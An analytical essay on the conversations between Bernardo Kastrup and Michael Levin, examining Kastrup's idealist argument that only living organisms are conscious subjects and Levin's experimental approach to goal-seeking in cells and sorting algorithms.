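# Bernardo Kastrup and Michael Levin on minds in cells, xenobots and machines

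## Kastrup, Levin and their recorded conversations

Since October 2023, the philosopher Bernardo Kastrup and the biologist Michael Levin have recorded a series of conversations about which things have minds. Both reject the usual assumption that only animals with brains do. They disagree about which other things have minds, especially about machines.

Kastrup, who came to philosophy from engineering, has a doctorate in computer engineering, on reconfigurable computing and artificial intelligence, and a second in philosophy. According to the Rupert Spira Podcast (2022), he started his career at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where he began working on AI in connection with the Large Hadron Collider. He brings this experience of AI to his scepticism about conscious computers. He now directs Essentia Foundation, a non-profit that publishes science and philosophy in support of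 idealism, the position that reality is fundamentally mental.

Levin is a developmental biologist at Tufts University who studies how cells coordinate to build and repair a body. He too began partly in computing. The biography accompanying his *Collective Intelligence of the Agential Material of Life* lists bachelor's degrees in computer science and biology, a Harvard doctorate and more than 430 peer-reviewed publications. Much of his work concerns bioelectricity, the electrical signals that pass between cells of all kinds, not just neurons. In the best-known result, described by McCormick in *Does a Worm Have Thoughts?*, Levin's laboratory briefly scrambled the electrical signalling among a flatworm's cells without changing its genes, and cells that should have regrown a tail built a second head, with eyes and a brain. When the researchers cut off both heads and left the remainder in plain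 water, it grew two heads again. In IAI TV's interview *Michael Levin*, he says his group's medical aim is to find ways to "communicate anatomical goals to groups of cells", so that doctors could prompt tissue to rebuild a damaged structure without directing each molecule.

Kastrup holds that the only conscious subjects are living organisms and the universe as a whole, so a computer is not a subject, however clever its output. Levin treats mind as a matter of degree and wants to find out by experiment how much of it a given system has. He does not think that the system's material, or whether it evolved or was built, decides the answer beforehand. Their disagreement is indirect, because Kastrup is mostly asking what has experiences, while Levin's experiments test for learning, memory and the pursuit of goals. A system could do well on all of Levin's tests without that settling whether it has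 experiences.

### Experience, intelligence, agency and metacognition

The conversations often mix four notions that need separating. The fullest source for separating them is *Bernardo Kastrup, Richard Watson, and Mike Levin*, a talk of about 80 minutes on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast. Watson, a computer scientist turned evolutionary theorist, asks most of the questions.

When Kastrup says that an organism is conscious and a computer is not, he means only that the organism has experience and the computer doesn't. Experience is whatever a subject feels, such as the sting of a paper cut before the person thinks about it or reacts. Something is a subject if there is something it is like to be it.

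Kastrup uses "intelligence" to mean a capacity to process information and solve problems. A phone that reroutes a driver around a traffic jam has a little of it, but whether the phone feels anything is a separate question. Kastrup's own example is a savant who could perform extraordinary calculations after an injury and who, if asked for his method, would say only that he knew the answer.

Agency causes the most trouble because the speakers use the word in different senses. For Levin, it is the capacity to act towards goals, and it comes in degrees. A dog that finds the kitchen door shut and goes round through the garden to reach its bowl is plainly an agent in this sense. Watson used a narrower sense when he asked Kastrup whether living things have "genuine agency", by which he meant doing something of one's own volition that one's genes did not cause. Kastrup answered in Watson's sense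 and tied agency to symbolic thought, the ability to decide on a course and give that decision as the reason. On that reading, a purely instinctive animal has no agency, and the dog may not qualify. Later in the same talk, though, Kastrup wondered whether the universe outside all organisms might be a "causally effective agent" with an instinctive bias, which is much closer to Levin's usage.

Metacognition is awareness of one's own mental states. A reader who notices that her mind has wandered is using it, but she was already experiencing the daydream before she noticed. Kastrup cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Schooler showing that an experience and a person's awareness of it can differ, so what people report may not match what they experienced. He also cites a hypothesis from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi that states associated with the prefrontal cortex make a second copy of other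 mental states, and that people report the copy.

This matters for the question of where minds exist, because a creature with experience but no metacognition could never tell anyone about it. Its silence would then be poor evidence that it has no experience. Kastrup supports the point with blindsight, a condition in which people catch a ball that they say they cannot see. The example is weaker than he suggests, because many neuroscientists interpret blindsight as vision without visual experience. If they are right, it shows intelligent behaviour without experience, rather than experience without metacognition.

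### Analytic idealism, dissociation and diverse intelligence

Kastrup's analytic idealism holds that everything that exists is mental, and that matter is how mental states look from outside. His argument, as he put it to Watson, starts from the claim that experience is all anyone has before they begin to theorise. People then add matter that exists outside all experience to explain what they experience, which leaves them with what philosophers call the hard problem of how something without experience could give rise to it. Kastrup proposes to avoid this problem by not adding such matter. A physicalist can fairly reply that a universal mind is also an addition, since nobody's own experience includes it.

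Kastrup told Watson that evolution accounts for higher mental functions such as planning and self-reflection, but not for experience itself. Later in the talk he said he finds it very implausible that standard neo-Darwinian theory can explain symbolic thought. By his dating, symbolic thought appeared 30,000 to 50,000 years ago, some 200,000 years after the genetic change that made it possible, and he doubts the theory can explain an ability that lay unused for so long. He offered this as a personal opinion and added that people who disagree can still be analytic idealists.

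If there is one mind, Kastrup has to explain why people cannot read each other's thoughts. His answer is dissociation, a psychiatric term for cases in which part of a person's mind loses access to another part. In his theory, the same process divides the one universal mind into separate private minds, which he calls alters, and a living organism is what an alter looks like from outside. *With Reality in Mind*, Adventures in Awareness' page for a course Kastrup taught in 2024, uses his image of whirlpools in an ocean, each with its own activity but all made of water. In his theory, whatever lies outside all organisms also has a point of view, which is why his short list of subjects includes the universe as a whole.

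Kastrup does not think that this universal subject deliberates. He told Levin and Watson that metacognition in a brain requires closed loops, in which information travels from one region to another and back. He argued that the universe is expanding too fast for light to complete such a loop between its distant regions. The universe may therefore be enormously intelligent, in the spontaneous way of a savant, but it is very unlikely to be thinking about its own thoughts. Levin asked why slow loops would be a problem, since a very large mind might think very slowly. Kastrup replied that the signal would never catch up. He added that quantum entanglement, the correlation between separated particles, could not close the loops either, because a theorem shows that it cannot carry information. Levin asked whether the theorem applied only to external observers, and Kastrup said that it did. Levin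 suggested that the theorem would then show only that observers like us could not detect the loops.

Kastrup granted the possibility. But human thought also feels unextended from within, he said, and yet scanners show signals passing between brain regions, so anyone who thinks the universe works differently must explain why the rules should change with scale. He remarked that he was not used to being the conservative in a conversation. Essentia Foundation's *Analytic Idealism and the possibility of a meta-conscious cosmic mind*, an otherwise friendly essay, argues that his claims about the universal mind sometimes seem inconsistent with the rest of his theory.

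Levin instead starts from diverse intelligence, which Thought Economics defines as the study of minds, and of how things pursue goals and solve problems, in any system, whether a lone cell or a piece of software that sorts a list. Its practitioners take methods that psychologists developed for animals and apply them to tissues, robots, software and engineered organisms such as xenobots, which are tiny self-moving bodies assembled from frog cells. Diverse intelligence is a research field rather than a theory of what exists, so both physicalists and idealists could work in it.

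### The record

Most of the dates below come from Levin Lab's *Audio & Video Interviews*. Tufts University's *Audio/Video Interviews* matches it on the four recordings from October 2023 to March 2024. Adventures in Awareness, which appears repeatedly, is a British series of online events and courses.

| Date | Recording | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2023 | Idea Cast interview series | 1 h 5 min |
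| 25 November 2023 | Adventures in Awareness, part 1 | 1 h 38 min |
| 24 January 2024 | Adventures in Awareness, part 2 | 1 h 40 min |
| 3 March 2024 | Adventures in Awareness, part 3 | 2 h 2 min |
| Undated, probably 2024 | Three-way talk with Richard Watson | about 1 h 20 min |
| 18 February 2025 | "Frontiers of Thought", Adventures in Awareness | 2 h 2 min |
| 24 September 2025 | Live dialogue, Adventures in Awareness | scheduled for 2 h |

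Some of these dates are when the recordings were released, not when the dialogues took place. After the first dialogue, the host wrote to Adventures in Awareness subscribers that a second live round would follow on 22 December, a month before the date Levin's laboratory gives for part 2. The third dialogue was a live session of Kastrup's course on 3 March 2024, so its recording and release dates are the same.

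The Watson talk is undated but probably took place in 2024. In it, Kastrup says that Schooler published his finding 22 years earlier, and Schooler's paper on the gap between experience and people's awareness of it came out in 2002. The estimate could be off by a year if Kastrup's count was approximate.

"Frontiers of Thought" is probably a re-release of the third dialogue, since it has the same host and the same length to the minute, although matching lengths alone cannot prove it. The September 2025 dialogue was new. Adventures in Awareness' *Michael Levin* (2025) announced it as a live event at which the two men would update each other on their work, and afterwards offered the recording. Two days later three "excerpts" appeared, of 79, 17 and 14 minutes. The label implies that they are parts of longer recordings, so they do not add to the count. The total is six separate conversations,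 or seven if "Frontiers of Thought" is original.

No joint conversation from 2026 is on record. Levin Lab's list of interviews has none, but its latest entry dates from 10 March. The lab's *Talks*, which runs to 14 October 2026, has none either, though it covers lectures and would not normally include a podcast.

Only the Watson talk appears to have a full written transcript. Software produced it, and the podcast warns of errors in wording and in who is speaking. The physicist David Bohm appears as "David Baum", and Kastrup's "alters" at one point become "altars". For the other conversations, the written evidence comes mostly from the host, who was selling tickets, but his messages do establish some of the subjects. The first dialogue dealt with whether cells and organs have conscious inner lives and with what might make a future machine conscious. For September 2025, he announced a discussion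 of the definition of life, ways to demonstrate intelligence, and Levin's idea of a Platonic space, a realm of patterns, including kinds of mind, that physical systems can express. In a later post, Adventures in Awareness described the two men as agreeing that mind is fundamental to reality and debating where one mind ends and another begins. The host also wrote, as a joking "spoiler alert", that Levin thinks there are no boundaries at all, but this is a promoter's summary and not a safe basis for an argument. Titles such as "Cells that hear & learn" are also weak evidence, because they identify a topic without giving anyone's position on it.

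### Levin's findings in idealist hands

Kastrup's Essentia Foundation has taken a close interest in Levin's laboratory. Its *DNA & neurons cannot explain life & consciousness* (9 May 2025) introduces a video in which Kastrup discusses Levin alongside the neuroscientist Christof Koch. According to the text, neither scientist makes "explicit metaphysical claims" in his work, but their findings and views are "very much in line with analytic idealism".

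A finding can easily be consistent with analytic idealism, as Kastrup's own remarks to Watson show. He said his theory can accommodate Levin's suggestion that single cells have a simple form of metacognition, although he personally doubts it. He also said the theory is compatible with either undirected evolution or evolution with an instinctive direction. If the theory fits either answer to these questions, experiments on flatworms or frog cells cannot be strong evidence for it. They may still challenge the view that only brains can store memories or solve problems, but many physicalists do not hold that view.

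The foundation's concession is also out of date. The announcement for the September 2025 dialogue already described Levin as increasingly open about his philosophical ideas. The host's later post reports that he called physicalism "dead on arrival", on the grounds that mathematical truths shape physical events without being physical. In *Ingressing Minds*, published in the journal *Philosophies* in September, Levin (2026) himself argues that his field's results "suggest non-physicalist models of mind", and that some minds are patterns on the same spectrum as the truths of mathematics.

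This brings Levin closer to Kastrup only in that both reject physicalism. It does not make Levin an idealist, because his patterns enter a physical world that he does not reduce to mental states in setting out these hypotheses. He also proposes that such patterns are not limited to living things, and says that his framework "erases artificial distinctions between organisms and machines", whereas Kastrup's case against conscious computers depends on such a distinction.

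## Kastrup's argument that living organisms are subjects and computers are not

Kastrup worked out his case against conscious computers years before his first recorded conversation with Levin. A blog essay he wrote for general readers, Scientific American's *Sentient Robots, Conscious Spoons and Other Cheerful Follies*, contains most of it in short form. He gives the detailed reasoning in two academic papers, *An Ontological Solution to the Mind-Body Problem* (2017) and *The Universe in Consciousness* (2018). The argument has seven steps:

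1. Experience is the only thing anyone has before starting to theorise.
2. Matter is how experience looks from outside.
3. The division of matter into particles belongs to the image that a perceiver has, not to the perceiver.
4. Inanimate objects have boundaries only by convention, whereas subjects have definite ones.
5. The only subjects are therefore living organisms and the universe as a whole.
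6. Metabolism is what a private mind looks like from outside, and a circuit full of switches does not resemble it.
7. Anyone who wants to make a new subject must therefore create life from non-living matter, a process called abiogenesis.

In Kastrup's theory, a computer, like a stone, is part of how the universal mind looks from outside. He denies only that a computer has a private point of view.

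### Experience, matter and pixels

A physicalist can agree that people know their experience before they know anything else, and still hold that matter existed first. Kastrup rejects this position because of the hard problem, and he admits in the 2017 paper that his argument depends on that problem being fatal to physicalism. He considers it absurd to deny the problem, because he thinks this amounts to denying that experience exists. But he concedes that he cannot refute someone who expects a solution one day. He asks that reader to follow the argument to its end and then judge which theory assumes less.

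The 2018 paper adds an example from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. A field of tightly packed yellow and red dots looks orange from far enough away. If someone replaces the red with a green whose wavelength differs from yellow's by the same amount, the field no longer looks orange, although the pattern of differences is the same. Kastrup concludes that patterns of difference do not determine what an experience is like, and he holds that physics describes only such patterns. A physicalist can answer that the two fields also differ in the wavelengths themselves and in the receptors they excite. The example shows that one sparse description leaves out the colour, but not that every physical description has to.

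Kastrup extends consciousness from brains to the universe by arguing that brains consist of the same stuff as everything else, so it would be arbitrary to say that only their activity comes with experience. As circumstantial evidence, he adds that matter at the largest scales forms a network resembling a brain. This is hard to reconcile with his view of computers. He rejects the likeness between brains and computers because people can find it only by ignoring chemistry, moisture and energy supply, but a web of galaxies has no more of these in common with a brain than a chip does. His objection to treating abstract structure as evidence of consciousness in computers therefore applies to the universe too.

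Kastrup uses the pixel analogy against panpsychists, who take experience to be a basic property of matter. Many of them infer that each particle has a tiny experience of its own and that these combine into a person's experience. He replies that particles are only the smallest parts into which physicists can divide what they perceive, with or without instruments. He compares them to the pixels in a television picture of a woman, which make up the picture but not the woman herself.

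This is a good reply to a bad inference, but it cannot show that a particle or a computer lacks experience. It also raises a problem for Kastrup's next step, because the outline of a body is as much a part of the perceived image as its particles are. If panpsychists may not infer the structure of a mind from the image, Kastrup needs to explain why he may infer the mind's boundary from it.

### The edges of a subject

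Kastrup's reason is that each person knows the boundary of their own body from within. In the 2018 paper, he contrasts this boundary with that of a car. If the spark plugs belong to the car because it cannot run without them, then so do the fuel, the air needed to burn it, the road under the tyres and the gravity that gives them grip. People therefore draw the car's boundary where it is convenient. He argues that a body is different because perception and will both end at its surface. A person senses the light that reaches her retina but not the light that hits a wall, and she can move her arm, but not a chair, just by intending to. He takes the contrast from the philosopher Freya Mathews, who holds that the boundaries between subjects are objective, while those of rocks and mountains are largely a matter of naming.

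This boundary probably doesn't separate organisms from machines. A warehouse robot registers only the light that enters its camera, not the light that hits the wall, and its controller can move the robot's arm but not the shelf beside it. Kastrup's answer, given to the podcaster Andrea Hiott in *What is Consciousness and Where Can We Find It?*, is that a camera senses without experiencing what it senses. He may be right, but then he is excluding the robot because he has already judged that it experiences nothing, not because it lacks such a boundary.

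The boundary of a body is also less clear than the contrast with the car requires. Hair has no feeling, a paralysed leg does not obey the will, and the gut is full of bacteria that help with digestion. Kastrup mentions the liver, whose workings nobody seems to feel, and answers that they may correspond to experiences the person cannot report. He can give that answer, but if a subject includes experiences she knows nothing about, she cannot find her own boundary by noticing where her perception and will end.

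He also appeals to an argument from physics that the mathematician John von Neumann made in the 1930s. Inanimate quantum systems become entangled when they interact, von Neumann reasoned, so the whole inanimate universe forms one indivisible chain that only observation by a conscious being breaks. On that account, the boundary between a computer and the rest of the universe is arbitrary, while that of a living observer is not. But the idea that consciousness breaks the chain is a minority interpretation of quantum mechanics, and Kastrup's own evidence for it concerns human observers, not amoebae.

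The argument from boundaries works better against software than against hardware. Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, argues that AI can never be conscious because people can copy, reset and repeat a program, whereas every organism is a unique individual with an irreversible history. If one program runs on a thousand servers, it is hard to say whether that would make one subject or a thousand, but this difficulty does not show that there would be none.

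*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (Bekkers and Ciaunica, 2026) offers a criterion that seems to me better than Kastrup's.

 

Bekkers and Ciaunica's "Biological Idealism" builds on Kastrup's theory and keeps his ocean metaphor, but it distinguishes passive ripples, which are objects, from whirlpools that sustain themselves, which are subjects. An organism counts as a subject because it actively maintains its own boundary, which a car does not do. This criterion doesn't depend on what anyone feels. It also weakens the case against machines, because a robot that fuelled and rebuilt itself would arguably be a whirlpool, whatever it was made of. Bekkers and Ciaunica cite Levin's work as independent support for requiring that subjects be alive, although Levin himself rejects a sharp line between organisms and machines.

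### Why metabolism is the mark

Kastrup's own reasons for choosing metabolism are different. In the 2017 paper, he starts with people, the only case anyone knows from within, who have private experiences and metabolise. He adds that when metabolism slows or stops, dissociation seems to weaken or end, so metabolism appears to sustain it. Other organisms also behave somewhat like people. Some amoebae, for instance, pick sand grains out of the mud and build symmetrical, vase-shaped shells. Finally, he argues that nothing else in nature resembles metabolism, with its DNA, protein folding and cell division, so all living things form one natural class with a clear boundary.

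A weakness of the inference from one's own case is that it doesn't show which traits matter for experience. People metabolise, but they also have neurons, learn, pursue goals and descend from other living things, and all of these traits accompany experience in the one case known from within. Someone who treated neurons as the mark of experience would exclude plants and amoebae, and someone who chose learning might include some machines. Likeness to known life is reasonable evidence that a chimpanzee has experiences, since it shares all these traits. A lack of likeness is weaker evidence that a computer has none, since nobody knows which of the missing traits matters.

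Slowing metabolism does not show whether metabolism or information processing is what matters, because a brain that runs short of energy also stops processing information. A physicalist will add that experience itself fades in such cases, not its separation from a wider mind. The 2018 paper relies on Kastrup's own earlier work for the opposite interpretation.

In this argument, behaviour is evidence that amoebae are subjects, but not that robots are. Both papers set robots aside in a parenthesis because engineers built them to simulate living things, which is a sound reason. An unsigned reply, evidently Kastrup's, in the comments under *The illusion of AI understanding and creativity* (2024), his latest known essay on AI, compares AI to shop-window mannequins. They look human because people made them look human, and nobody concludes that they understand anything. Humanlike talk from a system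 trained on human talk is also poor evidence of experience. But setting this evidence aside leaves open whether machines have experience, and the mannequin comparison does not cover abilities that nobody designed or trained into a machine, which are the kind Levin looks for.

Kastrup also draws on psychiatry to argue that dissociation has an outward appearance. Patients with dissociative identity disorder have several alters, and in a 2014 study their brain scans differed from those of actors imitating the condition. A 2015 report described a German woman who had some alters that claimed to be blind. When a blind alter was in control, the brain activity that normally accompanies sight was missing, even though her eyes were open. It returned when a sighted alter took over. If dissociation within a person shows up on a scan, he argues, dissociation in the universal mind should also have an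 outward appearance, and living bodies are the natural candidate.

Yet the woman's alters shared one body and one metabolism. To her doctors, the dissociation looked like a change in brain activity, not a new organism. Kastrup allows for dissociation within dissociation, so the case does not contradict him, but it does not support his specific claim that private minds are linked to metabolism.

### Kidneys, aeroplanes and water pipes

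In *The lunacy of 'machine consciousness'*, Kastrup argues that a computer simulating a brain is no more likely to have experiences than his iMac would be to urinate on his desk if it simulated a kidney down to the last molecule. He is answering a view, common among people who expect conscious computers, that a sufficiently exact copy of a brain's activity would be enough for consciousness.

Whether a simulated brain would have experience depends on what experience is like. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a simulated calculator does add. Functionalists, who hold that a mind consists in what a system does and not in its material, think experience is more like adding. Kastrup thinks it is more like urine, which a simulated kidney does not produce. The kidney analogy illustrates his view but gives functionalists no reason to share it. A reader commenting under the article as TiborZ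 Koos raised another difficulty: a dialysis machine does a kidney's work without any living cells, because it filters real blood instead of modelling the process. The analogy therefore counts only against simulated brains and does not rule out experience in an artificial device that does what a brain does.

Kastrup also argues that brains and computers look alike only to people who ignore almost everything about them. A brain is moist and carbon-based, gets its energy from the molecule ATP and signals by releasing neurotransmitters. A computer is dry silicon that moves electric charge through switches. He thinks it is arbitrary to ignore these differences and compare only the flow of information. But the right level of comparison depends on the property in question. A wing, for example, can be made of feathers or aluminium, though the two materials have little in common.

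The philosopher Susan Schneider made a similar point against him in an online debate. To show that two unlike things need not share every ability, Kastrup had asked why humans cannot fly by flapping their arms, given that birds can fly by flapping their wings. Schneider replied that if the Wright brothers had believed only birds could fly, they would not have tried to build an aeroplane. The debate ran out of time, and within minutes Kastrup began writing his answer, *AI won't be conscious, and here is why*.

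He concedes to her that a private mind in silicon is possible in principle, and says he cannot categorically refute it. He says the same of a nineteenth-century teapot orbiting Saturn, which nobody should take seriously without a reason, and he argues that the aeroplane example gives no such reason for silicon minds. Ordinary computers and future AI machines, including those with analogue or brain-inspired chips, use the same materials and work by moving charge around. If silicon can have a private mind, he argues, a present-day phone may already have one, and switching it off may be murder. If the phone has none, faster chips and different software give no reason to expect one in a future machine.

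Even on Kastrup's own theory, sameness of material is not enough to establish his conclusion. A living body and a corpse consist of much the same material, but he holds that only the living body is what a private mind looks like, because of its activity. A defender of conscious AI could likewise argue that a future machine differs from a phone in its activity, but she would then have to say which activity matters and why.

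Kastrup next replaces the electricity with water. Pipes can serve as wires and valves as transistors, so a large enough plumbing system could compute anything a chip can. He estimates that the plumbing of a typical house does the work of five to ten transistors. Hardly anyone thinks the house feels anything, and he asks how adding more pipes could give it an inner life.

Functionalists can reply that they think organisation matters, not just quantity, and some would accept that plumbing organised like a working brain would be conscious. A more awkward problem for Kastrup is that his question applies equally to neurons, since nobody can explain how adding neurons produces experience any better than they can explain how adding pipes would.

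Kastrup replies that brains do not produce consciousness. In his view a brain is what a private mind looks like, so there need not be a point at which adding neurons makes experience begin. This is consistent, but it means the comparison with water pipes adds little to his argument. Used against a physicalist, the comparison restates the hard problem, which applies to brains as much as to plumbing. An idealist thinks nothing produces experience, but still has to explain why a brain is the appearance of a private mind and plumbing is not, and the only explanation Kastrup gives is metabolism.

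### No good reason, or impossible?

In his reply to Schneider, Kastrup claims only that there is no good reason to believe in conscious computers. In the 2017 paper, he writes more bluntly that "there will be nothing it is like" to be a machine that behaves exactly like an organism, but a few lines later he says only that there is no empirical reason to think otherwise. The two claims are compatible if the flat denial follows from his theory and the weaker claim is meant for everyone. People who do not share his theory need only answer the weaker claim.

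In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) calls it dubious to say either that AI is of course not conscious or that it probably already is. Kastrup objects that this sort of open-mindedness would equally protect belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because everyone knows of at least one physical thing that is accompanied by an inner life, and computers now do much that only such things used to do. Schneider is also more selective than Kastrup's reply suggests. In *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, she denies that language models like ChatGPT are conscious but regards some other existing systems as serious contenders.

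In the 2024 essay, Kastrup made claims that his argument doesn't need. He wrote that language models treat words as meaningless squiggles, learn which squiggles tend to follow which, and recycle human work without understanding or creating anything. The recent advances in mathematics that Fleming calls "staggering" are hard to describe as recycling, so they count against his claim about creativity. They don't count against his argument about experience, because he has always treated intelligence and consciousness as separate.

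His more recent public remarks on AI concern business and politics. Dispatches Europe's *Euclyd CEO Bernardo Kastrup*, an undated interview from late 2025 or 2026, presents him as head of a company that designs chips for running AI models in data centres. In it he warns that people could misuse AI to concentrate power, but he does not discuss whether AI could be conscious. In about mid-2025, his foundation warned in an unsigned introduction to an essay by Colborn that people who believe machines are conscious may end up believing that conscious beings are mere machines.

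### Life as the condition for an artificial subject

In Kastrup's theory, consciousness is all that exists, so nobody could create it. To make an artificial subject, an engineer would have to bring about a new dissociation in the universal mind, and because dissociation looks like life, she would have to make something alive. He argues that copying the brain's flow of information reproduces only the form, and he likens this to what the physicist Richard Feynman called cargo cult science. But if chemists made a metabolising organism from non-living ingredients, it would be a subject under his theory.

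Others tie experience to life without being idealists. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends "biological naturalism" in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* and argues in an essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Critics can ask how living matter produces experience and why no machine could do the same. That objection does not apply directly to Kastrup, who does not think that living matter produces experience. But he faces a version of it, because he has to explain why a private mind should always look like metabolism, and so far he has argued only that metabolism is the most plausible candidate.

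According to Mind Matters, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and a colleague argue more broadly in a joint paper that once people stop thinking consciousness requires human biology, they will find it harder to exclude silicon systems just for being silicon. Kastrup can accept this, since he already counts amoebae as subjects and excludes computers because they lack metabolism. The harder question for him is how much metabolism can vary. DNA, protein folding and cell division are features of life on Earth, and an organism elsewhere might obtain energy and maintain itself through quite different chemistry. If he counted that as metabolism, he would need a reason not to count the same processes in a machine made of metal and run on electricity.

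## How Levin looks for mind, and his exchange with Kastrup about single cells

Levin doesn't think a system's material can settle whether it has a mind, so he has little need to decide which chemistry counts as metabolism. His framework, TAME (Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere), treats how much mind a system has as an engineering problem, to be solved by finding which way of thinking about the system best helps people predict what it will do. Levin, in *TAME video my recording trimmed*, compares this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which people may credit a system with beliefs and goals when that helps them predict it. A thermos keeps soup hot and lemonade cold, but nobody needs to suppose it knows the difference, because a simpler explanation covers everything it does.

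### Goals, persuadability and the cognitive light cone

The common measure in TAME is the pursuit of goals. Levin defines a goal as a state that a system has some ability to reach, whether or not it knows it is doing so. In Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, he says that even a bowling ball has a tiny goal in this sense. An engineer building a roller coaster must work out how to get the car up the hill, but can rely on the car to come down by itself. An agent, in his definition, also measures something, compares the result with a set point and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does.

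Levin ranks systems on an "axis of persuadability", according to what it takes to change their behaviour. To change how a mechanical clock behaves, someone has to alter its parts. A thermostat's owner can change its set point without knowing how the boiler works. A dog trainer can use rewards and know nothing about neurons. With another person, a good reason may be enough. Levin wants scientists to find a system's place on this axis by trying different tools on it. He has in mind evidence like his two-headed flatworms, because changing their electrical signals was more like resetting a thermostat than rewiring a boiler.

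On this view, a claim about a system's level of cognition is a claim about which tools work on it, so it depends partly on who is using them. Levin accepts this, and says that people who estimate another system's intelligence are taking an intelligence test themselves. That may be a good rule for a laboratory, but it doesn't suit Kastrup's question, because a dog's trainer may affect how persuadable it is but not whether it hurts when someone treads on its paw.

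Levin's cognitive light cone measures the size of a system's goals by the most distant states, in space and time, that the system can work towards. A tick follows a chemical in its immediate surroundings. A dog has some memory and foresight, but it will never care what happens in the next town in two weeks. A person can work for world peace or be sad that the sun will burn out. The cone can grow when parts join up. A single cell looks after its own small needs, but a salamander's cells together rebuild an amputated leg and stop when it is complete.

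The cone gives odd results for some machines. A probe that steered itself to Pluto over nine years, correcting every drift from its course, would seem to have a far larger cone than a dog. Levin could answer that the goal belongs to the engineers, but he doesn't want a system's origin to matter. He could also say, as he suggests in the lecture, that a system's own goals are those whose failure causes it stress. He would then need a definition of stress that doesn't already assume a mind. Some of his recent work tries to make such comparisons more exact. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) define biological intelligence as how efficiently a system searches a space of possible solutions.

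Levin defends the continuum by pointing out that every adult began as a single cell and that no stage of development marks the arrival of a mind. In *Unconventional Selves*, he concludes that continuity should be the default assumption and that anyone who believes in a sharp line has to show where it is. But gradual change can cross a threshold, as cooling water does when it freezes. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which Levin co-wrote, is more cautious and says that both the continuous and the discontinuous view rest on substantial theoretical assumptions. The argument from development isn't a problem for Kastrup, because a fertilised egg is already alive. He and Levin disagree about the earlier transition from chemistry to life.

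Levin says he gets criticism from two directions. Molecular biologists like machine metaphors for cells but not mental ones. Organicists, who think a living thing is more than a collection of mechanisms, welcome the idea of mind in tissues but want a firm line between life and machines. Footnotes2Plato's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024) is an organicist reading that treats mechanisms as parts of wider living processes. It also points to "Why TAME is lame", a "caustic critique" by the systems biologist Johannes Jaeger. An organicist can therefore agree with Kastrup about machines without being an idealist. Levin has since moved further from both groups. In a November 2025 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Michael Levin*), he puts behavioural science at the bottom of the sciences and treats physics as the part that deals with very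 simple, low-agency systems.

### Goal-seeking in sorting algorithms

If material doesn't matter, goal-seeking should also appear in things that aren't alive. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for it in short programs that put numbers in order. Students have worked with these programs for decades and every step can be inspected, so an undiscovered mechanism could not explain any surprising behavior. Sorting also very roughly resembles the way an embryo's cells arrange its organs from head to tail.

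Normally one controller sees the whole list and moves the numbers about. The researchers instead gave each number its own copy of the rule, ran all the copies in parallel and called each number a cell. They did this with three standard methods:

- In bubble sort, a cell compares itself with a neighbour and swaps places if the two are in the wrong order.
- In insertion sort, a cell waits until everything to its left is in order and then moves left past any larger neighbour.
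- In selection sort, a cell aims for the far left and takes that place if the occupant is larger. If not, it aims one place further right.

They then "froze" up to three cells. Some frozen cells could not start a move but could still be swapped by another cell, and others could not move at all. The distributed versions handled frozen cells better than the ordinary ones did. Distributed bubble sort left an average of 2.64 cells out of order with three movable frozen cells, and 5.37 with three immovable ones.

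Levin is most interested in what the researchers call delayed gratification, in which a list becomes less ordered for a while and then makes up the loss. He follows the psychologist William James, who noted that a magnet never goes round a barrier to reach another magnet, whereas Romeo will find a way round to Juliet. The researchers scored it as follows:

D = (later gain in order − earlier loss) / earlier loss

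A list that lost 4 points of order and then gained 5 would score 0.25. The average score for distributed bubble sort rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three, and for insertion sort it rose from 1.10 to 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues conclude that bubble and insertion sort backtrack more when they meet frozen cells, and so their movements are not just random.

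This is a generous interpretation. A list that ends up in order must gain more than it loses along the way, so we should expect positive scores. It is more interesting that the score rises with the number of frozen cells, but the score only compares the size of a recovery with the size of the setback before it. It cannot show that anything accepted the setback for the sake of the recovery. No cell checks whether its moves are improving the list, and the researchers describe the rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback". In his answers for Levin Lab, Levin says that open-loop emergence, where simple rules reliably produce something complex, does not call for cognitive concepts. He can reply that these lists also reach their goal despite obstacles that the rules make no provision for, and he thinks that does call for cognitive concepts.

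The researchers also mixed cells that followed different rules in one list. The list still ended up sorted, but during sorting, cells with the same rule tended to cluster, although no cell could detect another's rule. The table gives the highest share of cells whose neighbour followed the same rule. A random mixture of two types starts at 0.5. In the control, the two types had different labels but identical rules.

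| Mixture | Control | Different rules | Different rules, repeated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Insertion and selection | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The effect should be compared with the control, not with 0.5, and by that measure it is fairly small, especially for bubble and insertion sort. The most likely cause is a difference in speed. Selection sort needs about 1,100 swaps to finish, while each of the others needs nearly 2,500, so its cells probably reach their places first and end up side by side. The researchers tested this by repeating numbers, so that equal numbers with the same rule could stay together without disrupting the sorted order. Clustering then lasted to the end only in the two mixtures that included selection sort. The researchers accept that speed can explain the result.

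In *Unconventional Selves*, Levin describes the clustering more dramatically, as one of the algorithms' "weird side quests" and as a new kind of freedom that is neither determined nor random. But these algorithms are deterministic. Although nobody programmed them to cluster, the rules and the starting order determine the clustering just as they determine the sorting.

In a March 2026 forum post, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim draws on a critique by Brett Hall to object that Levin changed what he was studying when he gave each number its own rule. He was then studying a simulation of many interacting agents, and such simulations have produced unplanned patterns since John Conway's Game of Life in 1970. This is a good objection to the claims about clustering, which can occur only when the numbers have their own rules. It is weaker against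 the claims about delayed gratification, because the ordinary algorithms showed that too.

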